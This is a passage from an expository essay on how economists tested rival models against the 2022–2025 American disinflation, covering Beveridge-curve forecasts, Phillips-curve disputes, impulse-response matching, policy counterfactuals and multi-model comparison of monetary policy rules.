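In the summer of 2022, two groups of economists looked at the same American labour market and made incompatible forecasts. Philosophers call a test that decides between rival theories a crucial experiment. Their usual example is a test of two theories of light. Newton's theory, in which light consists of particles, predicted that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory predicted that it travels more slowly. Léon Foucault found in 1850 that light is slower in water. Duhem used this example to argue that physics has no crucial experiments. Besides the problem of auxiliary assumptions, he pointed out that refuting one theory does not prove its rival, because the truth may be a third theory that nobody has thought of. Physicists later concluded that light behaves like neither ordinary particles nor ordinary waves.

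A test can still come close to the ideal if the rivals publish clearly different forecasts in advance and economists can check the main auxiliary assumptions. The American disinflation met these conditions unusually well for the question of unemployment, but badly for the question of why inflation had risen.

### The forecasts

Inflation, as measured by the personal consumption expenditures price index, reached 7.25 percent in June 2022, a forty-year high. The Federal Reserve had begun raising its interest rate in March, when there were about two job vacancies for every unemployed person. Most economists thought vacancies had to fall before inflation could return to 2 percent, but they disagreed about how much unemployment would rise as a result.

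The Beveridge curve, which relates vacancies to unemployment, slopes downward because firms post many vacancies in booms, when few people are out of work. Olivier Blanchard, Alex Domash and Lawrence Summers argued in July 2022 that vacancies had never fallen far without a large rise in unemployment, and that the chance of a soft landing, meaning disinflation without a recession, was close to zero. Money and Banking's *Can vacancies plunge without a significant rise of unemployment?* also called a large disinflation without a recession "highly unlikely".

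In a June speech that The Nation quoted, Summers had already said that containing inflation would take five years of 6 percent unemployment, two years of 7.5 percent or one year of 10 percent. According to the journalist Ryan Cooper (2024), Summers assumed that 5 percent unemployment would keep inflation steady. On that assumption, all three paths involve the same total extra unemployment, equivalent to five percentage points for one year.

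The opposing forecast came from inside the Federal Reserve. Figura and Waller (2022), in *What does the Beveridge curve tell us*, built theirs from the flows of people into and out of unemployment. (Andrew Figura was on the Federal Reserve's staff and Christopher Waller was one of its governors.) Each month, a share s of employed people become unemployed, and a share f of unemployed people find work. Unemployment, U, is steady when the two flows are equal, so that (1 − U)s = Uf. The chance of finding work depends on the number of vacancies, V, per unemployed person:

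f = μ(V/U)^σ

Here μ is how efficiently the labour market matches people with jobs, and σ is how strongly extra vacancies help people find work. (It has nothing to do with the σ in Galí's demand equation.) Putting the two together gives the Beveridge curve:

U = s / (s + μ(V/U)^σ)

Figura and Waller estimated μ at 0.27 and σ at 0.3 from data for 2009 to 2019, and set s at 1.1 percent. When the vacancy rate is 7 percent, as it was in mid-2022, the equation gives an unemployment rate of about 3.1 percent. At that rate there are 2.26 vacancies per unemployed person and 34.5 percent of the unemployed find work each month, so unemployment is 1.1 / (1.1 + 34.5), or 3.1 percent. If the vacancy rate falls to 4.6 percent, its level before the pandemic, 28.9 percent find work each month and unemployment is 3.7 percent. Cutting vacancies by a third therefore lowers the chance of finding a job by only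 a sixth and raises unemployment by 0.6 points.

A second cut of the same size in the vacancy rate, from 4.6 to 2.2 percent, would remove about half of the remaining vacancies and add about 1.3 points to unemployment. The Beveridge curve is therefore steep when vacancies are plentiful and flatter when they are scarce.

The answer depends on σ, and even more on layoffs. The table shows how many percentage points unemployment rises when the vacancy rate falls from 7 to 4.6 percent.

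| Change in the share of workers becoming unemployed | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Up 10 percent | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Up 25 percent | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Up 50 percent | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.3 |

That share rose by about 20 percent around the mild 2001 recession and by 50 percent in the 2007–2009 recession. The same equation can therefore produce a soft landing or a severe recession. Figura and Waller expected few extra layoffs, because a vacancy rate of 4.6 percent is still high by historical standards and layoffs usually jump only when demand for labour is weak. This was a judgement about history that the equation does not imply.

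It also explained why the historical record looked so discouraging. In past recessions vacancies fell and layoffs rose at the same time, so a line through the data is much flatter than the curve traced when only vacancies fall. Figura and Waller admitted that a large fall in vacancies without a recession would be unprecedented, but a ratio of two vacancies per unemployed person was also unprecedented in their data. On 1 August, according to Central Banking's *Blanchard and Summers clash with Fed over soft landing*, Blanchard, Domash and Summers replied that unemployment would have to rise palpably to bring inflation down.

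### The outcome

The vacancy rate fell by a little over 20 percent between early 2022 and August 2023, a drop never before seen outside a recession. *What Does the Beveridge Curve Tell Us* (Figura and Waller, 2024) reported that unemployment rose by only 0.2 points over that period. By June 2024 the vacancy rate was 4.9 percent and unemployment was 4.1 percent. In August 2025 unemployment was 4.3 percent, there was roughly one vacancy per unemployed person, and inflation was 2.7 percent, still above the Federal Reserve's target. Unemployment had not reached 5 percent at any point, so the economy followed none of Summers's three paths.

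When Figura and Waller evaluated their own work in 2024, they did not adjust the model in their favour, although Waller had voted for the rate increases. With σ re-estimated at 0.38 instead of 0.3, the model predicted that unemployment would rise by 0.85 points rather than 0.6 if the vacancy rate fell to 4.6 percent. For the fall in vacancies up to September 2023, their equation predicted a 0.6-point rise in unemployment, three times the actual increase. They attributed the difference to a small decline in the share of workers becoming unemployed, since a 5 percent change in that share changes unemployment by about 0.3 points.

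The most important auxiliary assumption concerned layoffs, and this time economists could check it. Three separate measures of layoffs, from household and employer surveys, hardly changed after early 2022. As vacancies fell, unemployment changed little in all four regions of the United States and rose only modestly in Britain, Canada and Australia. These are not independent tests, because the countries shared a pandemic and an energy shock, but they make it less likely that the American outcome was due to chance.

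In *Revisiting the Phillips and Beveridge Curves* (2024), Benigno and Eggertsson rebuilt both forecasts and traced the disagreement mainly to the value of one exponent, σ. Blanchard, Domash and Summers had used the same matching function as Figura and Waller but kept the number of hires constant as vacancies fell, so their equation makes unemployment proportional to (V/U)^−σ. In Figura and Waller's equation, U/(1 − U) is proportional to the same quantity. Since 1 − U hardly changes, the two equations give almost the same answer for the same σ. The table shows the unemployment rate that each equation predicts when vacancies fall from just under two per unemployed person, as in March 2022, to one.

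| Value of σ | Blanchard, Domash and Summers's equation | Figura and Waller's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 4.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.50 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 0.68 | 5.8% | 5.7% |

The hard landing is in the bottom row and the soft one in the top row. Benigno and Eggertsson found that swapping the two values of σ reverses the forecasts, so that Blanchard's group predicts the soft landing. Both values are within the range of published estimates, about 0.3 to 0.7. The two differ largely because economists measure hiring in different ways. The higher one is based on all hires, including people who move straight from one job to another, while the lower one counts only unemployed people who find work, about a fifth of new hires. Benigno and Eggertsson accept that the narrower measure suits this matching function better, so there was already a reason in 2022 to prefer the lower value.

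The outcome favours the lower value, by a margin that depends on how accurate such forecasts usually are. In June 2024, when there were 1.2 vacancies per unemployed person, the hard-landing curve predicted unemployment of 5.1 percent and the soft-landing curve 4.3 percent. The actual rate was 4.06 percent. If each forecast has a standard error of half a point, this evidence favours the soft landing by about 8 to 1. By August 2025, with one vacancy per unemployed person, the forecasts were 5.8 and 4.5 percent and the actual rate was 4.3 percent, which raises the ratio to about 80 to 1. If the standard error is instead three-quarters of a point, the August 2025 ratio falls to about 7 to 1.

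The losing side could keep its equation by revising the assumption that hires stay constant. Benigno and Eggertsson show that a steady decline in hires after March 2022 makes the equation fit the data exactly. But that revision came after the event and, unlike the hypothesis that Neptune existed, predicted nothing new. Blanchard's next major paper on the subject, written with Ben Bernanke in 2023, attributed most of the early surge in inflation to energy prices and supply disruptions, and only a small part at first to the tight labour market. That is consistent with inflation falling without a large rise in unemployment once supply recovered, but the paper does not defend the Beveridge argument.

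Older data might have helped in 2022. Benigno and Eggertsson found five inflation surges since 1913 in which vacancies outnumbered the unemployed. After the Second World War, vacancies per unemployed person fell from seven to one while unemployment rose from 1.2 to 4 percent. The adjustments after the Korean War and in the late 1960s were also mild. Only the cooling after the First World War was clearly painful, because the Federal Reserve tightened so hard that prices fell by 15 percent. However, nobody collected vacancy data in the modern way before 2000, and a wartime economy is an uncertain guide to 2022.

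### Two explanations of the inflation

The soft landing ruled out one view about unemployment, but economists could still explain the inflation in incompatible ways. Before 2020, most economists thought the Phillips curve was flat. Benigno and Eggertsson calculated that, with the flat slope Hazell and co-authors had estimated from American states, cutting inflation by 4.2 points through slack alone would take 12.2 extra points of unemployment. Inflation fell without such a rise in unemployment, so either the curve was steeper than economists had thought or something other than slack had moved inflation.

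Benigno and Eggertsson take the first view. In their account the curve has a kink at one vacancy per unemployed person:

- below the kink, core inflation (which leaves out food and energy) rises by 0.52 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of V/U
- above it, core inflation rises by 5.35 points

Doubling V/U from 0.5 to 1 therefore adds 0.4 points to inflation, while doubling it from 1 to 2 adds 3.7. Benigno and Eggertsson explain this with an observation Phillips made in 1958, that workers resist wage cuts when jobs are scarce but employers bid wages up quickly when workers are scarce. The relevant wage for a firm that wants to expand is that of a new recruit, and in 2021 and 2022 people who changed jobs received much larger raises than people who stayed. Supply shocks also have a larger effect above the kink. Benigno and Eggertsson attribute about three-quarters of the rise in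 core inflation from 2 to 6.2 percent to demand, and the rest to supply. On this account, disinflation came with little rise in unemployment because the economy moved back down the steep part of the curve.

Paul Beaudry, Chenyu Hou and Franck Portier keep the flat Phillips curve. They argue that households judge overall inflation from a few prices they see often, such as rent, food and petrol. When supply shocks push up many of these at once, households expect higher inflation, which raises actual inflation through the Phillips curve. Chodorow-Reich (2024), in *Discussion*, expresses this mechanism in two lines of algebra. Suppose people expect next quarter's inflation to be half of this quarter's, and the labour market has no effect. A supply shock that directly adds 1 point to inflation then adds about 2 points in total, because inflation and expected inflation raise each other.

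Phillips curves have a long record of fitting the past and then failing, but the flat curve passes one demanding test. Hazell (2024), in *Comment on “The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks”*, estimated it on data from 1984 to mid-2020 and then put in the actual paths of unemployment, energy prices and household expectations. The predictions followed inflation closely up to its peak of about 7 percent. Hazell thought this success was an important advantage over theories that economists had modified after seeing the 2020s, which he feared might be "post hoc theorizing".

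It is a weaker test than a forecast, though, because the calculation uses expectations from after 2020, which rose along with inflation. The result also depends on whose expectations the economist uses. Hazell succeeded with the University of Michigan's survey of households, but with expectations from professional forecasters, financial markets or the Cleveland Fed, predicted inflation was about 2 points too low throughout 2021. Hazell defended the household survey by arguing that most firms are run by ordinary people and do not employ forecasters.

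Whether the estimates show a kink also depends on the measure of expectations. Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2025), in *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation*, estimated how much steeper the curve becomes when vacancies outnumber the unemployed. On national data from 1988 to 2023, the extra slope was 4.05 with the Cleveland Fed's measure, which relies on professional forecasters and financial markets, and 0.01 with the household survey. Even with the Cleveland Fed's measure, the extra slope fell to 1.26 and was no longer statistically significant once the equation also included past inflation and allowed a jump at the kink.

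Beaudry and colleagues then compared 19 American cities. They first estimated an extra slope of 2.86, and an earlier study by Giulia Gitti had also found steepening in city data. When they added time fixed effects, the estimate fell to −0.43, with a standard error of 0.59. They therefore suspect that national influences, such as supply shocks and expectations, had produced the apparent steepening.

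This is good evidence against a kink that operates city by city, but weaker evidence against a national one, because the fixed effects also remove the national shortage of workers, and a firm that sells everywhere may raise its prices everywhere. Beaudry and colleagues acknowledged that the steepening could be purely national. They called the evidence for it fragile, but said the two explanations were "hard to disentangle" and advised against dismissing either.

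Chodorow-Reich defended the kink using different measures. He replaced consumer prices with the price index for everything the economy produces, because the theory concerns the prices that producers set. He also used professional forecasts, and measured tightness by vacancies per unemployed person or by the time it takes to fill a vacancy. With these choices, inflation rose noticeably only when the labour market was very tight. Unlike Benigno and Eggertsson, he attributed the kink to recruiting becoming slow and expensive when workers are scarce. In a published comment, Chodorow-Reich (2024) called the data "perfectly consistent" with a non-linear curve but conceded that they lacked the variation to support a stronger claim. In his slides, he wrote that a non-linear curve is hard to rule in or out with "one or two historical episodes".

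Hazell raised a third possibility, that demand drove up inflation without a kink in the Phillips curve. The American government paid out stimulus worth 13 percent of annual output in late 2020 and early 2021. If each dollar raised output by two dollars over time, and each extra percent of output added 0.08 points to inflation, the stimulus would have added a little over 2 points. A multiplier of two is high, but Hazell thought it plausible because the Federal Reserve was slow to raise interest rates. A flat curve is therefore not enough to show that supply shocks caused the inflation.

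Policymakers will need to know which explanation is right when the next supply shock arrives. If workers are easy to find at the time, the kinked curve implies that inflation will mostly fade without a strong policy response. But if household expectations drive inflation, waiting to respond could let it become entrenched.

### Demand and supply shares that move

Other economists have tried to divide the inflation between demand and supply directly. Lansing (2025), in *Demand versus Supply*, found that demand explained 43 percent of the variation in inflation from February 2020 and supply 13 percent. The paper also found that the many earlier studies had reached no consensus. An extended version, presented at a conference in January 2026, shows how easily these estimated shares change.

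Lansing (2026), in *Demand versus Supply*, relates the change in inflation over twelve months to changes in labour-market slack, supply-chain pressure, expected inflation and past inflation. He then attributes to each variable the part of inflation's variance that comes from that variable and inflation moving together. When professional forecasts measure expected inflation and vacancies per unemployed person measure slack, demand accounts for 48 percent and supply for 14 percent. The table shows the results when the Michigan household survey replaces the professional forecasts. The unemployment gap is the difference between unemployment and an official estimate of its normal level.

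| Measure of slack | Data end | Demand | Supply | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies per unemployed person | December 2024 | 45.8% | 6.0% | 40.1% |
| Unemployment gap | December 2024 | 15.1% | 9.1% | 62.8% |
| Vacancies per unemployed person | August 2025 | 62.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Unemployment gap | August 2025 | 25.7% | 29.6% | 22.1% |

The second row resembles the findings of Beaudry and colleagues, who used the unemployment gap and household expectations. The same equation leads to a different conclusion if vacancies replace the unemployment gap or if the sample includes eight more months of data. Lansing prefers vacancies per unemployed person, which forecasts inflation better in data going back to 1960. The unemployment gap swung sharply in 2020, so it explains little of the later movement in inflation.

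The extra eight months matter because households' expected inflation jumped from 2.8 percent in December 2024 to 6.6 percent in May 2025, possibly because of tariffs, while actual inflation barely moved. The expectations account did badly in this small test. If household expectations feed almost one for one into inflation, as they do in the equations that Beaudry and colleagues estimate, inflation should have risen by several points. Supporters of the account can reply that firms did not share the households' alarm, but the argument for using the household survey was that it stands in for firms' expectations, so this reply also weakens the case for the survey's success in 2021.

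### What the episode eliminated

The disinflation most clearly contradicted the claim that vacancies could not fall far from their 2022 level without a large rise in unemployment. Summers's estimate of the unemployment needed to contain inflation was off by much more than this Beveridge forecast. The flat Phillips curve combined with professional forecasters' expectations also did badly, failing to account for about 2 percentage points of inflation in 2021.

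Nobody has tested the claim that inflation would have fallen without higher interest rates. A September article in Fortune (2022) described a group of economists who blamed supply problems for most of the inflation and doubted that rate increases could reduce it much. The Federal Reserve raised its rate above 5 percent anyway, so we cannot observe what inflation would have done at a lower rate. The soft landing is consistent with both successful monetary policy on a steep Phillips curve and supply chains that recovered on their own.

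No family of models disappeared. The matching function that Blanchard, Domash and Summers used is still standard, and with a lower σ it predicts the soft landing. Both the flat and the kinked versions of the New Keynesian model survive. Larger DSGE models still attribute the inflation to different causes. Francesco Bianchi, Renato Faccini and Leonardo Melosi estimated one in which most of the inflation came from government spending that later taxes will not pay for. Smets and Wouters then extended that model so that the effect of any shock on government debt could be partly unfunded, and concluded that most of the rise and fall in inflation came from supply.

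## Ranking for a purpose: measured policy effects and many-model comparison

Central banks have to set an interest rate even when the evidence doesn't rule out several competing models, and many of the economists who advise them no longer expect to find a single best model. Some measure the effect of a policy separately and rank models only by how well they reproduce it. Others test each policy in many models and look for a policy that works tolerably in all of them.

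### Matching measured effects

Central banks respond to the economy, so a simple regression on the rate cuts of 2008 would suggest that lower rates reduce output, as Nakamura and Steinsson (2017) point out in *Identification in Macroeconomics*. Economists therefore look for rate changes that were not responses to the economy. In 2004 Christina and David Romer took the Fed's intended rate changes, removed the part that its staff's forecasts could explain, and treated the rest as a series of shocks.

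Impulse-response matching compares models with effects measured in this way:

1. The economist estimates how output, inflation and the interest rate move in the quarters after a shock, with a standard error for each estimate.
2. The economist puts a similar shock into a model and calculates the same responses.
3. A computer searches for the parameter values θ that minimise

J(θ) = Σ [(measured response − model response(θ)) / standard error]²

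where the sum covers every variable and quarter.

Suppose a surprise one-point rise in the interest rate is estimated to lower output by 0.20 percent, with a standard error of 0.04. In Galí's basic model, the same shock lowers output by 0.18 percent if a quarter of firms reprice each quarter, by 0.09 percent if half do, and not at all if every firm does. These predictions are 0.5, 2.75 and 5 standard errors from the estimate, so the evidence strongly favours sticky prices, and the economist doesn't have to explain any recession to reach that conclusion.

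Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans made the method popular in 2005 with a larger New Keynesian model. Their estimates implied that prices stay fixed for about two and a half quarters on average and wages for a little longer. Sticky wages mattered much more than sticky prices for matching the responses. Smets and Wouters, using marginal likelihood, found the two about equally important. The two criteria can give different results because one uses only the responses to a monetary shock, while the other uses all the movements in seven data series over four decades.

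Nakamura and Steinsson use the term "identified moments" for measured responses to isolated shocks. Calibrators usually match simpler moments, such as the variance of output, which depend on every shock and every equation in a model. An identified moment can test one part of a model almost regardless of the rest. For example, the American government has sent out stimulus cheques on randomly chosen dates, so economists could compare people who had received the money with people who had not. Households spent about 25 percent of it on non-durable goods within a quarter. A household that can borrow freely and plans over its lifetime would spend almost none of it so soon. If its savings earn 1 percent a quarter and it spends only the return, a $1,000 cheque raises its spending that quarter by $10. Models with borrowing limits come much closer to the measured $250, whether or not they assume sticky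 prices.

Such evidence rarely rules out all models but one, and Nakamura and Steinsson do not think it has to. They consider a statistic useful if it can reject an important group of models. National estimates of the government spending multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of spending, do not meet this standard because the more credible ones lie between 0.5 and 1, which fits both New Keynesian models and models with flexible prices. Comparisons between regions, which give 1.5 to 2, are better at distinguishing the two. Matching also has the weakness that Canova and Sala found, since quite different parameter values can produce similar responses.

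### Hours worked after a productivity improvement

RBC and sticky-price models seem to predict different changes in employment when technology improves. Suppose each hour of work starts to produce 1 percent more. In an RBC model, wages rise and people choose to work more. In a sticky-price model, most firms have not yet cut their prices, so customers buy only a little more. If sales rise by 0.4 percent, firms need about 0.6 percent fewer hours.

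Galí tested this in *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999) with a VAR for output per hour and hours worked. The forecast errors of a VAR mix technology shocks with other shocks. Galí separated them by assuming that only technology can change output per hour permanently, so a disturbance with only a temporary effect on it counts as a non-technology shock. Hours fell after the shocks Galí identified as technology shocks, and the other shocks explained why output and hours tend to rise and fall together. Galí concluded that the results were hard to reconcile with the RBC account of business cycles.

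Christiano, Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson objected in 2003 to Galí's use of the change in hours in his VAR. When they used the level of hours per person instead, hours rose after a technology shock. Hours per person can't grow or shrink forever, which is a reason to use the level, but they have drifted for decades at a time, which is a reason to use the change. Christiano and colleagues argued that the level version could explain why the change version had found a fall, and that it was much harder to explain the rise using the change version. John Fernald replied in 2007 that the rise came from slow drifts in hours and productivity that happened to coincide. When he allowed for breaks in the trend of productivity growth, hours fell in both versions.

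In 2008 Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan tested the method on artificial data from an RBC model. If shocks other than technology played more than a trivial role, the version using the change in hours led to the wrong conclusion that an RBC model could not have produced the data. The version using the level could not distinguish RBC models from sticky-price ones. They blamed the short American record, which forces economists to use a VAR with only a few lags, while the model's own VAR needs many more. Christiano and colleagues answered that the error is small when the artificial economy resembles the actual one, and that economists who saw the wide margins of error would in any case know not to conclude too much.

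More direct measures of technology did not end the dispute. Susanto Basu, Fernald and Miles Kimball corrected productivity for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, and found that hours fall at first after technology improves. Christiano and colleagues used an earlier version of the same series and found that hours rise. Francis and Ramey (2001), in *Is the Technology-Driven Real Business Cycle Hypothesis Dead?*, examined whether the shocks Galí identified could plausibly be technology shocks. Oil shocks and military build-ups did not predict them, as one would expect if they were.

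Even agreement on how employment responds to a technology improvement would not have decided between the models. A comment on Galí's *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* argued that employment can also fall in standard models with flexible prices if an improvement signals further improvements, because people then feel richer at once and postpone work until it pays better. In a New Keynesian model, hours can rise if the central bank cuts its interest rate enough for sales to keep up with productivity. Nakamura and Steinsson count the fall in hours as evidence against RBC models but concede that this evidence relies heavily on the assumptions used to isolate the shock. The response of output to a monetary shock is a better test, because a model with fully flexible prices cannot easily produce one.

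### Answering policy questions without choosing a model

Measured effects can sometimes answer a policy question directly. In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) ask what would have happened if a central bank had followed a different rule. They explain their method with a three-equation New Keynesian model.

Suppose a supply shock adds 1 point to inflation this quarter and 0.5 points next quarter, then disappears. The central bank raises its rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation, and an economist wants to know what would have happened had it raised the rate by 2.5 points. The economist has measured the effects of two kinds of departure from the existing rule:

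- An unexpected extra point this quarter lowers output by 0.77 percent and inflation by 0.15 points.
- An extra point announced now for next quarter lowers output by 0.53 percent and inflation by 0.26 points this quarter. Next quarter it lowers them by 0.77 percent and 0.15 points.

The economist looks for a mixture of the two that, added to what actually happened, makes the interest rate 2.5 times inflation in both quarters. That mixture is 0.82 points now and 0.33 points announced for next quarter. The middle column of the table shows the result, which exactly matches what the model gives if the central bank adopts the stricter rule.

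| | Actual rule | Stricter rule | Stricter rule, imposed by surprise each quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, this quarter | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Output, this quarter | −1.75 | −2.56 | −2.44 |
| Interest rate, this quarter | 1.55 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Inflation, next quarter | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Output, next quarter | −0.58 | −0.83 | −0.83 |

These numbers come from a model in which the slope of the Phillips curve is 0.2, but the economist does not need to know the slope. Households and firms in the model respond only to the interest rates they expect, so they behave the same whether a given path of rates comes from a new rule or from announced departures from the old one.

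The last column shows an older method by Sims and Zha, which uses only the first kind of departure. It satisfies the stricter rule by surprising the public each quarter, so people make decisions expecting the old rule to apply next quarter. The error is small here but would grow if the new policy lasted longer. *Are policy counterfactuals based on structural VAR's reliable?* tested VAR-based counterfactuals on New Keynesian models and found that the counterfactuals failed to capture the effects of a change in the central bank's rule.

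McKay and Wolf's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that policy affects people only through the expected path of the interest rate, which excludes models where people infer the state of the economy from the central bank's decisions. The second is that the economy responds in proportion to policy. This proportionality is doubtful if firms change prices more often when inflation is high, and assuming it rules out questions about a different inflation target. The method therefore answers the Lucas critique for a change in how a central bank reacts to booms and slumps, but not for Lucas's case of a government that permanently raises inflation. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) describes a closely related result as "a scope condition rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique".

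The method would also need twenty differently timed policy shocks to evaluate a new policy rule after a shock that lasted twenty quarters, but McKay and Wolf had only two. They proposed using the available shocks to approximate the new rule as closely as possible. For a fall in investment, they could closely approximate several rules, including a target for total spending, but not a fixed interest rate.

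Kocherlakota (2018), in *Practical Policy Evaluation*, goes further on the narrower question of individual rate decisions. Central banks usually decide whether to move the rate by a quarter of a point, knowing that they will decide again in a few weeks, and rarely choose a rule. If the public attributes an unusual decision to the bank's passing preferences, it has no reason to change its view of how the bank behaves. The bank can then estimate the consequences of a decision by regressing past outcomes on past decisions, and needs economic theory only to simplify the regression. This requires enough past decisions that varied for reasons unrelated to the economy.

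### Using models where the evidence runs out

Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, reviewed the popular series of interest-rate shocks and found that nearly all capture short-lived changes, and that even announcements about future policy moved rates for only a little longer. They therefore take the effects of short-lived changes from the data and use models only to extrapolate to changes far in the future.

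They matched four models to the measured effects of two series of shocks. One model has a single representative household, and another has many households with different incomes and limits on borrowing. The other two are versions of these in which people who set prices and wages give less weight to distant events, multiplying the usual weight by 0.65 for every quarter ahead. An event one year away then gets 18 percent of its usual weight, and one four years away gets 0.1 percent. All four models matched the measured responses about equally well, and the data contained very little information about the figure of 0.65.

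Caravello and colleagues then asked how volatile the economy would have been from 1960 to 2019 if the Federal Reserve had always minimised a sum of squared inflation, squared output gaps and squared changes in its interest rate. The table shows standard deviations in percentage points.

| | Inflation | Output | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1.98 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Representative household | 1.67 | 1.80 | 3.75 |
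| Different households | 1.63 | 1.77 | 3.50 |
| Representative household, distant events discounted | 1.68 | 1.58 | 3.69 |
| Different households, distant events discounted | 1.67 | 1.54 | 3.53 |
| Measured effects only | 1.80 | 2.15 | 2.84 |

They conclude that the answer comes mainly from the measured effects and that the choice of model hardly matters. The evidence supports the second point well, but the first is slightly overstated, because the measured effects alone deliver only 60 to 70 percent of the reduction in output volatility that the models predict. The four models also gave similar answers about the Great Recession. Without a lower limit on interest rates, the same policy would have cut the Fed's rate to about −5 percent.

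The models had different policy implications for the spring of 2021, when forecasts showed inflation staying high for a long time. In the two models without discounting, the Federal Reserve could have reduced inflation with little loss of output, and with a lower interest rate at first, by promising tighter policy years later. With discounting, such a promise hardly affects current inflation, so the Federal Reserve would have had to raise its rate sooner and accept lower output. The measured effects alone were too uncertain to resolve this difference.

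Economists have put great effort into modelling differences between households, but this barely changed the answers to these questions about total output and inflation. Assumptions about what people expect of distant policy changed them a lot, and nobody has measured those expectations well. Caravello and colleagues set the discounting parameter at 0.65, from the low end of the range in the literature. A higher value, meaning milder discounting, would narrow the gap between the models.

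Their method also avoids the objection that several shocks in the Smets–Wouters model have no clear meaning. An economist calculating the effect of a different interest rate needs the model only to describe how households and firms respond, and can take the state of the economy from ordinary forecasts. But if the economist estimates the whole model by likelihood, the doubtful shocks may still distort the estimated effects of policy.

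### Acting on uncertain estimates

All these methods give a central bank estimates, and banks commonly act on them as if they were exact. Suppose output is 2 percent too low, and an economist estimates that each point off the interest rate raises it by 0.5 percent, with a standard error of 0.25. Treating the estimate as exact, the bank cuts by 4 points. But a larger cut also magnifies the error in the estimate. The cut that minimises the expected squared miss is

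2 × 0.5 / (0.5² + 0.25²) = 3.2 points

which reduces the expected squared miss from 1.0 to 0.8. William Brainard made this argument for caution in 1967.

Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, extend it to whole paths of the interest rate. They compare the usual practice of plugging in point estimates with a Bayesian rule that averages over the possible effects. In simulations based on monetary VARs, the Bayesian rule did better in 95.1 to 99.9 percent of the possible economies they considered. They also measured regret, the extra loss compared with a bank that knew the true effects. The median regret from using point estimates was almost eight times that of the Bayesian rule when the bank acted by surprise each quarter, and three times when it announced its path in advance. The simulations drew the possible economies from the same estimates that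 the Bayesian rule uses, which probably helps it.

They then chose an eight-quarter rate path as if they were the Federal Reserve at the start of 2006. The Bayesian rule recommended raising the rate and then partly reversing the increase, whether or not the bank announced the path. The recommendation from the point estimates changed shape and even sign depending on whether the path was announced. An economist who reports only the best estimate of each effect can therefore give a bank erratic advice.

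### Running many models side by side

Other economists accept that they will not be able to select one model from the data, and compare the advice from many models instead. This used to require a team for each model and several conferences. The Macroeconomic Model Data Base, which Volker Wieland runs at Goethe University Frankfurt, lets one researcher make the comparison on a laptop. It held 38 models in November 2010 (Wieland 2010, *Model Comparison and Robustness*) and 169 as of *MMB release 3.4.1*.

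Models are not comparable as their builders leave them. One may measure inflation per quarter and another per year, and each has its own rule for the central bank. Wieland, Cwik and colleagues (2012), in *A New Comparative Approach to Macroeconomic Modeling and Policy Analysis*, set out a procedure that changes as little as possible:

1. Add equations that define a few common variables, such as annual inflation and the output gap, in terms of the model's own.
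2. Remove the model's rule for policy and put in a common one, written in the common variables.
3. Leave all the other equations alone.

The second step matters because two models with identical households and firms can give different answers if their central banks behave differently. In Galí's model, output falls 0.18 percent after a one-quarter surprise, but 0.26 percent if the surprise instead fades by half each quarter. Someone comparing the published results of two such models might wrongly attribute the difference to households and firms.

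John Taylor and Wieland used the database in 2012 to compare three models of the United States: Taylor's own from 1993, one by Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans, and one by Smets and Wouters. The models differ in structure, estimation method and sample period. Taylor and Wieland were surprised to find that, under a common rule, an unexpected change in the interest rate had very similar effects in all three.

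Günter Coenen and sixteen co-authors, also publishing in 2012, simulated seven kinds of fiscal stimulus in seven models used by policy institutions and compared the results with those from two academic models. The estimated effects were largely similar in size across the models. Spending and transfers to poorer households had large multipliers, particularly if the central bank did not raise its rate in response. Permanent increases in spending had much smaller effects at first, because households expect the taxes that will pay for them. These results help explain why Taylor, Wieland and two co-authors had estimated much smaller effects from the American stimulus of 2009 than the government's economists had. They had studied a permanent increase in spending in a New Keynesian model, while the government had assumed that interest rates would stay constant.

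Energy prices are the latest subject of model comparison. *Macroeconomic effects of carbon-intensive energy price changes* (Burgert, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, 2025) is a comparison by ten economists, and the central banks of Spain, Chile and the euro area have all issued it as a working paper. Four of the eight models in the database's latest release also concern oil or energy. In one, by Blanchard and Marianna Riggi, oil shocks did less damage in the 2000s than in the 1970s because of changes in rigidities, energy use and monetary policy. In another, the reason is improved energy efficiency. Running both under one policy rule would show how much of their difference comes from monetary policy, but not which explanation is right.

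### Robust rules and averages

Comparing models can also help policymakers choose a policy. McCallum has argued since the 1980s that economists should look for a rule that performs reasonably well in many models, even if it is the best in none. The rule that Taylor proposed in 1993 came partly from a Brookings Institution comparison of models, which he described as its crucial testing ground. The rule raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation and by half a point for each percent of the output gap.

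Suppose a bank has two models and three candidate rules, with these expected losses:

| Rule | Loss if model A is right | Loss if model B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Best for A | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Best for B | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Compromise | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The compromise has the lowest expected loss for any bank that puts the probability of model A between 25 and 90 percent. Two officials who disagree within that range could still vote for the same rule. But an official who is 95 percent sure of model A should prefer the rule designed for it.

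Model averaging needs such probabilities, and economists have no reliable source for them. Posterior odds tend to be extreme. The lead of 22 log points in Smets and Wouters's comparison would give one model practically all the weight. Economists therefore often weight models equally, which is also a judgement. Taylor and Wieland found that the rule that worked best in one of their three models could work badly in the others, although the models predicted similar effects from a policy surprise. A rule chosen to minimise the average loss across all three was more robust.

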